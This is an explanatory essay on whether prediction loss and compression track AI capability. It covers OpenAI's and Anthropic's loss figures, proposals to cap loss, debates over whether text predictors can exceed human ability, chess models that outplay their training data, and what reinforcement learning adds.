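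Qwen 72B, Llemma 34B and Jamba 52B compressed the mathematics papers almost equally well, to 0.415, 0.416 and 0.417 bits per character. But Qwen averaged 58 percent on the mathematics benchmarks, while Llemma and Jamba averaged 42 and 43. Huang and colleagues found that the Qwen models gave suspiciously high probabilities to even the least predictable words in two of these benchmarks. This suggested that the models had seen the questions in training, so the researchers left Qwen out of the mathematics correlation. Excluding it was reasonable, but the case shows that the choice of training text can greatly raise a score with little effect on compression in general.

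DeepSeek's coding models also did better than their compression predicted. One with 6.7 billion parameters compressed Python code to 0.262 bits per character and averaged 46.6 percent on the programming benchmarks, while Meta's similarly sized Code Llama compressed it to 0.268 bits and averaged 32.7 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained on private material resembling the tests, but they had no way to check.

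The correlation also depends on which text is compressed. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. The compression argument can explain this, since different texts have different causes, and learning how programs work doesn't teach a model much history. But the result still means that a model's loss on one kind of text is a poor measure of its general intelligence.

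Scores can't rise above 100 percent, so the relation also can't stay straight forever, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. The models averaged more than 80 percent on one common-sense benchmark, where the relation was looser. Huang and colleagues also left out poorly trained models, and they caution that the relation may not hold for abilities that haven't yet emerged. The models they tested had at most 72 billion parameters and are weak by today's standards.

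### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for much stronger models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on very large amounts of data. He supports this with the losses of OpenAI's base models on company code kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

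These losses look smaller than they would in bits because they use the natural logarithm, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. Dividing them by 0.693 converts them to bits. They also correspond to an average probability for the correct token,

average probability = e^(−loss),

which is the probability that would produce the same loss if the model gave it to every correct token.

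| Model | Loss | Bits per token | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| First model with major mathematical results | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | about 50% |

The difference between 40 and 47 percent seems too small to separate GPT-4 from a model that can do new mathematics, partly because both figures are averages over easy and hard tokens. Many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy to predict. If half of the tokens were certain, the average probability on the other half would be 14 percent for GPT-3.5, 16 percent for GPT-4 and 22 percent for the later model.

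Small differences also multiply over a long text. At these averages, GPT-4 would need about 1,313 bits to encode 1,000 tokens of code, and the later model about 1,096. The later model would therefore assign the whole passage a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high as GPT-4 would.

The size of the improvement also depends on the lowest possible loss on this code, which nobody knows. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed nearly half of the avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3.

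### Better models with the same loss

OpenAI's figures also show that ability can rise a great deal while loss hardly changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

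Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a comparison that supports the same point. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss in his figures, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 149.

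Pachocki himself says that reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, whereas a reasoning model gets much of its ability from text it generates as it works. Similarly, a notepad might make a person much better at solving the problems in a mathematics paper without making them any better at guessing its next word.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best models' scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models and did not appear in Anthropic's until late 2025. OpenAI's acceleration therefore happened while its models' loss was almost flat.

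Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and used more computing power to answer each question. Around then, progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch examined. Progress on the fourth, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, continued at its old rate. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may have focused less on such restricted conditions.

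### The sharp fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted the losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

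This analysis covers one company's models and one collection of code, so the cause of the sudden change may be specific to them. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. The change coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks METR should have considered it first. If it is right, the sharp fall is better evidence of OpenAI's difficulties before 2026 than of how fast prediction will improve.

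Some of the pattern could also come from the measurements. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the data may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well, so the change could hide some of GPT-4o's improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had only a little text to test on.

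If the sharp fall is real, ability should have risen faster too, but two indices of capability show no similar break. To explain this mismatch, METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. Prediction loss would not reflect such a difference because it is measured one token at a time. A model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much on a task that takes thousands of tokens of work. METR presents this only as a hypothesis. The indices may also contribute to the mismatch, since they depend on which tests they include and how their makers set the scale.

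### How much ability improves at a fixed loss

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress doesn't show up in the loss. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so he could measure the loss of the base models himself.

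Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from two things, the loss of its base model and its release date:

score = a + b × loss + c × date.

The number c is the yearly improvement that remains when the loss stays the same. It was estimated at 6.9 points, so if two models had base models with equal loss, the formula would predict a score 6.9 points higher for the one released a year later. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c equals 52 percent of their yearly improvement, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

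The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but the date represents every change over those 18 months that didn't affect the loss. Those changes probably include better reinforcement learning and more time to reason, but they could also include training data that resembled the benchmarks, as with Qwen. The estimate also doesn't mean that lower loss caused the other 48 percent, because developers who improved their base models may have improved other things at the same time.

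Ivanov's study answers one objection to OpenAI's figures. Ord had pointed out that recent models train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their improvement. Ivanov measured the loss on three collections of text (web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture) and found that the choice of collection made little difference. All the text was newer than the models' training data. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, and he left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine.

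### Loss as a limit on AI development

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that AI companies agree on limits to how low their models' loss could go. No company would go below a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring how its models behave. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to the proposal and published Anthropic's losses. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

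One drawback of a limit on loss is that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. A loss of 0.8 on one company's tidy, repetitive programs might correspond to 0.9 on another's. A limit might also lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers possibly more dangerous, according to The Rupture Brief. Lorica mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

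Ivanov calculates that, if his estimate applies to the leading models, limiting how low a model's loss can go could at most halve the speed of progress. He also worries that companies could raise a model's loss artificially to stay within the limit. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives any text containing one a probability of zero, so its loss on that text is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

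Some of these objections matter only if companies have a reason to manipulate the measure, and OpenAI faced no such limit when it trained the models in its data. But the concern about reinforcement learning also applies to the compression argument. If loss captured everything that makes a model capable, companies couldn't get around a limit by improving another stage of training.

### Measuring whole systems in bits

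One response is to keep the link between compression and ability but measure the compression of a whole system, including its tools. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, point out that earlier studies measured only the model, although many of the systems people now use also search documents, run programs and check their own work. In their method, a sender encodes a target as a short message, and a receiver with its own model and tools reconstructs the target from that message. Only the message counts towards the compressed length. They measure a tool's value by comparing the average length with and without it.

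They use arithmetic coding when the receiver must recover an exact text. When any of many outputs would be acceptable, they can use a method that sends fewer bits. A language model's random choices all depend on a starting number called a seed, so the sender can try up to 1,024 seeds until one produces an acceptable output, then send only that seed's number, which takes 10 bits. In one of their protein experiments, an output is acceptable if a program confirms that it has the required properties, even if its sequence differs from the original.

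Qin and Zhang tested this in five small settings, including chess moves, reversed text and questions that a system could answer from retrieved documents. Adding tools or other components shortened the messages in all five. Bits can therefore measure a tool's contribution, but this supports the compression argument less than it may seem to, because a system that can look up the target in a document needs only a very short message, even if its model has learned nothing about the subject. The message length excludes the document, much as most compression figures exclude the model's size. Also, a test that accepts any output that passes a check doesn't measure exact prediction of text.

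### From higher scores to understanding

The link between loss and ability is strongest as evidence about usefulness. If learning the statistics of text limited what a base model could do, its benchmark scores should eventually stop rising even as its loss kept falling. Huang and colleagues did not see this in the range they tested, except on benchmarks where the models were already close to answering every question correctly.

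Their results also partly address the worry that training does little to teach networks skills that hardly affect the average loss. School arithmetic problems make up a tiny part of any large collection of text. Yet Falcon 7B needed 0.541 bits per character to predict the mathematics papers and solved 4 percent of a set of such problems, while Mixtral 8x7B needed 0.394 bits and solved 53 percent. The model that was better at predicting mathematics papers was also much better at a skill that predicting them seldom requires directly. Some skills, such as counting long rows of letters, improve more slowly.

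The correlation is weaker evidence of understanding than of ability. A higher score on a written test doesn't show that a model has connected its words to anything outside language, which Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires. Higher scores are better evidence under Queloz and Beckmann's definition, by which understanding a subject means having a useful internal model of it. But the test problems have to be ones the system couldn't have solved by remembering similar ones, and the Qwen results show that this can be hard to ensure.

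It also leaves open what the models represent. A better predictor may do well on a trivia quiz because it has stored more facts. Stored answers are less likely to explain success on new programming problems, but a model might solve those with one general method or with a larger collection of narrow rules. The networks trained on taxi routes nearly always gave valid directions without having a coherent map, so we can't infer from a high score which of these a model has learned.

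In a comment on OpenAI's chart that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The compression argument gives a reason to expect new abilities as the loss falls, but it doesn't provide a way to predict that major mathematical results would begin at a loss of 0.76. To predict that, researchers would need to know which features of the text a model must represent to lower its loss from 0.91 to 0.76, and which problems it could then solve.

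## Whether human-written text limits what a predictor can do

Sutskever and Yudkowsky both argued that a model trained to continue human-written text need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Sutskever argued that a model could extrapolate from ordinary people to someone far wiser. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, did not rely on extrapolation. He argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so a system that trains on ordinary human writing already faces tasks that no human can do. For example, a mystery's author picks the murderer before writing, while a predictor has to work out who it is from the clues.

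### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each line shows the product of two prime numbers, then the two primes. Whoever made the list could pick 59 and 61, multiply them and write "3599, 59, 61". A predictor reads 3599 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Factoring a four-digit number is easy. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product.

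Hashes are a similar example. They are short scrambled strings that a supposedly one-way function computes from texts. Anyone can write a page that lists hashes, each followed by its original text, but a model would have to reverse the function to predict the texts.

Ordinary writing, too, can be harder to predict than to write. A reporter can wait for the count before writing that a candidate won, and scientists can run an experiment before writing it up, but a predictor has to estimate the outcome before reading it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post, uses an example that its author credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors keep careful notes on patients with a new disease that none of them understands. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A predictor can do fairly well by guessing that fevers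 often follow coughs. To do much better, it has to work out something about the disease that the doctors don't know.

Yudkowsky also notes that someone who knows you very well might foresee exactly where you will go wrong in a long calculation. An actress who played you with that knowledge would make your mistakes on stage without being prone to them herself. A model that reproduces human errors may therefore be able to avoid them.

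### What the argument establishes

Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the task can demand more than human intelligence, but he rejected the comparison because it sets perfect performance on the model's task against people's ordinary performance on theirs. Human brains also learn partly by predicting what they will sense, as Astral Codex Ten later argued, and predicting that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson, for instance, needed a model of what enormous numbers of particle collisions would produce.

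Yudkowsky replied that he was claiming only that human ability isn't enough to solve the model's task. He was arguing against the view that a system can't become smarter than people by learning to predict their writing. A later comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes the point in terms of training, which keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level. A model that predicts experimental results better than any scientist has a lower loss than one that only matches the scientists. Kulveit's objection doesn't refute this conclusion.

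A trained model may not learn to predict text perfectly, or gain the abilities that would require. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is extraordinarily hard. But a program can win a third of the time without learning anything about codes, so we can't infer what a program has learned from how hard perfect play would be.

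Yudkowsky's examples differ in how much a learner can gain from partial progress. A slightly better theory of a disease gives slightly better predictions of medical notes, so training can improve the theory a little at a time. This usually doesn't work for predicting a text from its hash, because understanding the hash function slightly better doesn't improve the predictions. The hash example is the clearest proof that prediction can be harder than writing, but medical notes are a more likely source of superhuman ability.

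Kulveit also doubts that a limited predictor would resemble the actress. People's random slips are effectively unpredictable, so trying to predict them would waste effort. Systematic errors are predictable, but the simplest way to predict them is often to go through the same faulty steps. A network that learned to do this would have learned the faulty method, whether or not it had also learned a better one.

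### Thinking in order to predict people, or by predicting them

Christiano agreed that a perfect predictor would be much smarter than a human, but asked where a real model's useful thinking comes from. The model might think in order to predict what a person would write, or it might do its best thinking by making those predictions.

Suppose we want a model to forecast an election. We could ask it to predict the result in tomorrow's newspaper, or to predict the written reasoning of someone who works through the polls and then gives a forecast. If the second approach gives a better forecast, the model has benefited from copying human steps of reasoning, which work for the same reasons they work when people use them.

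Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways, because models learn a good deal about how news stories go that people never notice. The direct method would be better if prediction were perfect, since a perfect predictor doesn't need to copy anyone's steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models came close to perfect prediction, so the question would have to be settled by experiment.

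The later success of reasoning models such as o1, whose gains over GPT-4o didn't show up in prediction loss, suggests that written steps matter a great deal. This doesn't settle Christiano's question, because reinforcement learning had changed the steps by then. Relying on human steps also wouldn't limit a system to human performance, since it could apply our methods for longer than any person and draw on far more knowledge.

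### What is true and what people would write

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that even a perfect predictor of the internet would not give us superhuman answers. Suppose a model had worked out how to solve alignment, the unsolved problem of making advanced AI reliably do what people intend. Given the words "The solution to alignment is", the model still wouldn't write the solution. Nobody on the internet has it, so the text that follows such a phrase there is a familiar proposal or a remark about how hard the problem is, and a good predictor would continue in the same way.

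Pretending that the passage comes from a textbook published in 2050 wouldn't help either. Millidge points out that such a passage on today's internet probably comes from a crank or from someone discussing how to prompt a language model. We could add more detail to steer the model, but we might need to add so much that we would nearly have to work out the answer ourselves.

A model might even go beyond its data at one stage of training and then lose this ability as it learned to predict the data better. Similarly, children who have learned the rule for the past tense often say "goed" until they learn that people say "went".

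Millidge was arguing against a claim in Janus's essay *Simulators* (Conjecture, 2022). Janus argues that what a model can learn from the writers in its data is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", not by the ability of the ablest writer. On this view, the writers each describe parts of a world that follows rules, and a model that learns the rules can apply them to situations nobody has written about, as a physicist can predict the path of a ball nobody has thrown.

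Janus cites the Decision Transformer, a system that can perform very well after learning only from random behaviour. It learns how actions and results go together, so a user can ask it for actions that lead to a good result.

Janus and Millidge disagree less than this suggests. Millidge's quotation leaves out Janus's bracketed qualification that extracting the knowledge may not be easy. Janus also says that training makes a model realistic rather than correct, and warns that asking it for an article from the future is probably a poor way to solve alignment. Millidge thinks that models probably contain discoveries that nobody has managed to extract.

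Whether a good prediction is also a true statement depends on the kind of text. In a patient's notes, the next words usually report what happened to the patient, so the best prediction is also the best medical forecast. A doctor could give a model the start of a new patient's notes and read off the probability that the next words report a fever. But if the doctor wrote "The cause of this disease is", the same model would predict whatever theory doctors currently believe, even if it is mistaken, because the words that follow record their opinions. Text prediction can therefore give superhuman answers where people record facts they couldn't have foreseen.

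Millidge thinks that training a model to answer questions doesn't remove the difficulty. The model then predicts what a helpful answerer would say instead of what a stranger on the internet would say, but the answerer in the examples doesn't know how to solve alignment either.

### Chess games with the result first

A reader called titotal raised a similar objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. A model trained on every human chess game might learn to predict the champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, which would take a brilliant understanding of the game, but it would then play like a human and lose to Stockfish, a program designed to win. Another reader, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games named the winner first, someone could tell the model that White wins and have it play White. Shlomi expected that it would then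 play at a superhuman level.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, gives a reason to doubt this:

P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins).

Suppose people find a brilliant move in only 1 percent of games, and that it raises White's chance of winning from 45 to 90 percent. Telling the model that White wins raises the move's probability only from 1 to about 2 percent, because most of White's wins come without it. The model would play like the people who won, most of whom missed the move.

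The predictor still contains the information needed to find the brilliant move. A program could use the predictor to estimate White's chance of winning after each legal move, then play the move with the highest estimate. It would choose the brilliant move every time. The predictor has learned only from human games, but the program uses the predictor's estimates to judge moves instead of imitating human players.

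### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a simpler way to get better play from a predictor. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on records of chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models received the moves and results, but no rules or pictures of the board. When tested against Stockfish, the first two reached ratings of around 1,500, well above any player in their training games, but the third did no better than the players in its own.

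The improvement came from changing how the models chose among their predictions. Ordinarily, a language model picks each token as often as its probability says. A setting called the temperature, written τ, changes this. It replaces each probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ),

so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone and a lower one favours the likeliest tokens. Suppose that in some position 60 percent of players find the right move, and the rest are evenly divided between two blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move 60 percent of the time. At 0.5, this rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 82 percent, and near zero the model almost always plays it. The effect is like a majority vote. Each player makes mistakes, but different players make different ones, and the vote removes them.

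Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, a perfect predictor at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of the players it learned from. It makes each move exactly as often as the players do on average, so its score is an average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best one. This human ceiling applies to a system that perfectly imitates a group of people and does nothing else. The chess models got past it because the researchers lowered the temperature, so the models no longer imitated the players exactly.

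Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weaker players mostly play sensibly but lose through occasional blunders.

A majority vote doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why the third model failed to improve on its teachers. In common positions, stronger players chose from a narrower range of moves, so they had fewer individual errors to cancel out. A rating of 1,500 is far below the ratings of the best human players. Zhang and colleagues say their result is about removing errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

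### Learning from specialists

The proof about perfect imitation assumes that every author is equally likely to write about every subject. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 percent of the time about their own field and 50 percent about the other's, and each writes 90 percent of the text about their own field, with the other writing the rest. On a test that is half law and half medicine, each would score 70 percent. A perfect predictor of their writing would score 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 percent, even at a temperature of 1. On any single question, though, it would still do no better than the one who knew more.

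Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas by training GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each expert was right about only a fifth of the facts. With 100 experts, the model got over 80 percent right, because the experts' errors were spread over many answers and the correct one was usually the most common. In another experiment, each expert knew between 1 and 10 percent of the facts, but the model could still do well if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

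They also describe a way for a model to answer questions that no single expert could. One person may know who directed a film and another where that director was born, but nobody may know both. A model that has learned how to link facts in general can combine these two to say where the film's director was born. This can produce a new answer, whereas voting and specialization can only select one that somebody already had. Many scientific discoveries also combine facts from separate fields, though they usually require much more than linking two facts.

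### Results beyond the human record

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release.

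*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes how, three days after that release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. The proofs show that for one of these calculations, the permanent of a square grid of numbers, the number of operations needed rises faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

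Forecasting is closer to Yudkowsky's example of predicting the news. AFP (2026), in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, reported that AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. This puts them at about the level of the best people rather than far beyond it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison on questions from that summer, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie.

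These results refute the claim that a system built on a text predictor can't go beyond what people have done. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy, and generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. Alpöge's help doesn't save the claim, because Alpöge hadn't proved the hypothesis without Claude.

They don't show that learning to predict text was enough. Companies had post-trained these systems by rewarding correct work, and the systems could search through many approaches and use software to check their proofs. A proof checker solves Millidge's problem, at least in mathematics, because it judges a proof by whether every step is valid, regardless of how likely anyone was to write it. If a base model had been given the text "Proof of the Riemann hypothesis:" to continue, a flawed attempt would have been a reasonable prediction, because until November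 2026 every attempt on the internet was flawed or incomplete.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

Researchers have tried to separate what reinforcement learning teaches a model from what it draws out of the base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

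1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Many attempts can therefore reveal an ability that a single attempt would nearly always miss.

Yue and colleagues compared base models on mathematics problems with versions whose only post-training was reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

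A model could reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems that the base model solved. In 24 of 25 cases, at least one attempt contained a valid solution. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, and made some problems harder to solve at all. Training on the outputs of a stronger model did add new kinds of reasoning.

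Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion from 20 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Much of the models' improvement came from finishing before they ran out of tokens, or from being right more often on problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. Solving new problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved and found that only about five of these successes held up. But the starting models had already learned to reason at length, so this study shows less about what a pure text predictor can do.

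The results for a more specialized task were very different. In *AuXSpec* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 27 billion parameters, already fine-tuned for the task, to write exact formal descriptions of what computer programs should do. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model could not, the starting model solved one that the trained model could not, and neither solved another ten. Reinforcement learning can therefore substantially widen the range of problems a model solves in practice, but whether it teaches new abilities is still debated, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

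The distinction also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct decisions in a row and a base model makes each one correctly 90 percent of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of each decision to 99 percent, the model would succeed about 13 percent of the time. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but it would be very unlikely to complete the proof in any practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

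*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a more useful distinction. Rewarding a model for good answers it already sometimes gives makes those answers more common. A system that also searches, uses tools or gets new information can change more, because it can reach results it would practically never have produced before. On this view, new abilities come from the whole arrangement, of which reinforcement learning is one part.

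The mathematical results fit this account well. Learning to predict text gave the models their knowledge of mathematics and a large stock of human methods, without which a search would have had to start from random symbols. This is consistent with Pachocki's view that later techniques harness the intelligence of a compressor. Rewards then helped the models use those methods more reliably, and proof checkers identified which new results the systems could safely build on. A long proof would probably have failed at some step without these later stages.

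Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning can take models past the human level, but only where there is a reliable way to judge their work. Software can check a proof that no human could have found, and events eventually show whether a forecast was right. No comparable check exists for an essay about justice or a plan for the next fifty years. If human graders can't tell an excellent answer from a merely convincing one, rewarding the answers they prefer won't reliably teach a model the difference.

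### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more basic objection to text prediction in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. People have models of the world, he said, but a system that imitates what they say doesn't acquire one just by doing so. It learns to predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world would let it predict what will happen. Sutton thinks that intelligence comes from pursuing goals, acting, and learning from the consequences, and that a language model in training does none of these.

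The medical notes are a counterexample to the first part of this, since predicting them means predicting what will happen to a patient as well as what a doctor will write. Othello-GPT also learned to represent a board from lists of moves alone. Sutton's point about action is harder to answer, because a model that only reads notes can't try a treatment. As with the barometer diary, it depends on experiments other people have run.

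Sutton told Patel that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore weak evidence against him. The forecasting results are better evidence because the questions are about real events that nobody has yet described. But companies had also trained those systems with rewards, the kind of learning Sutton recommends. A base model that matched professional forecasters without such training would challenge his view much more directly.
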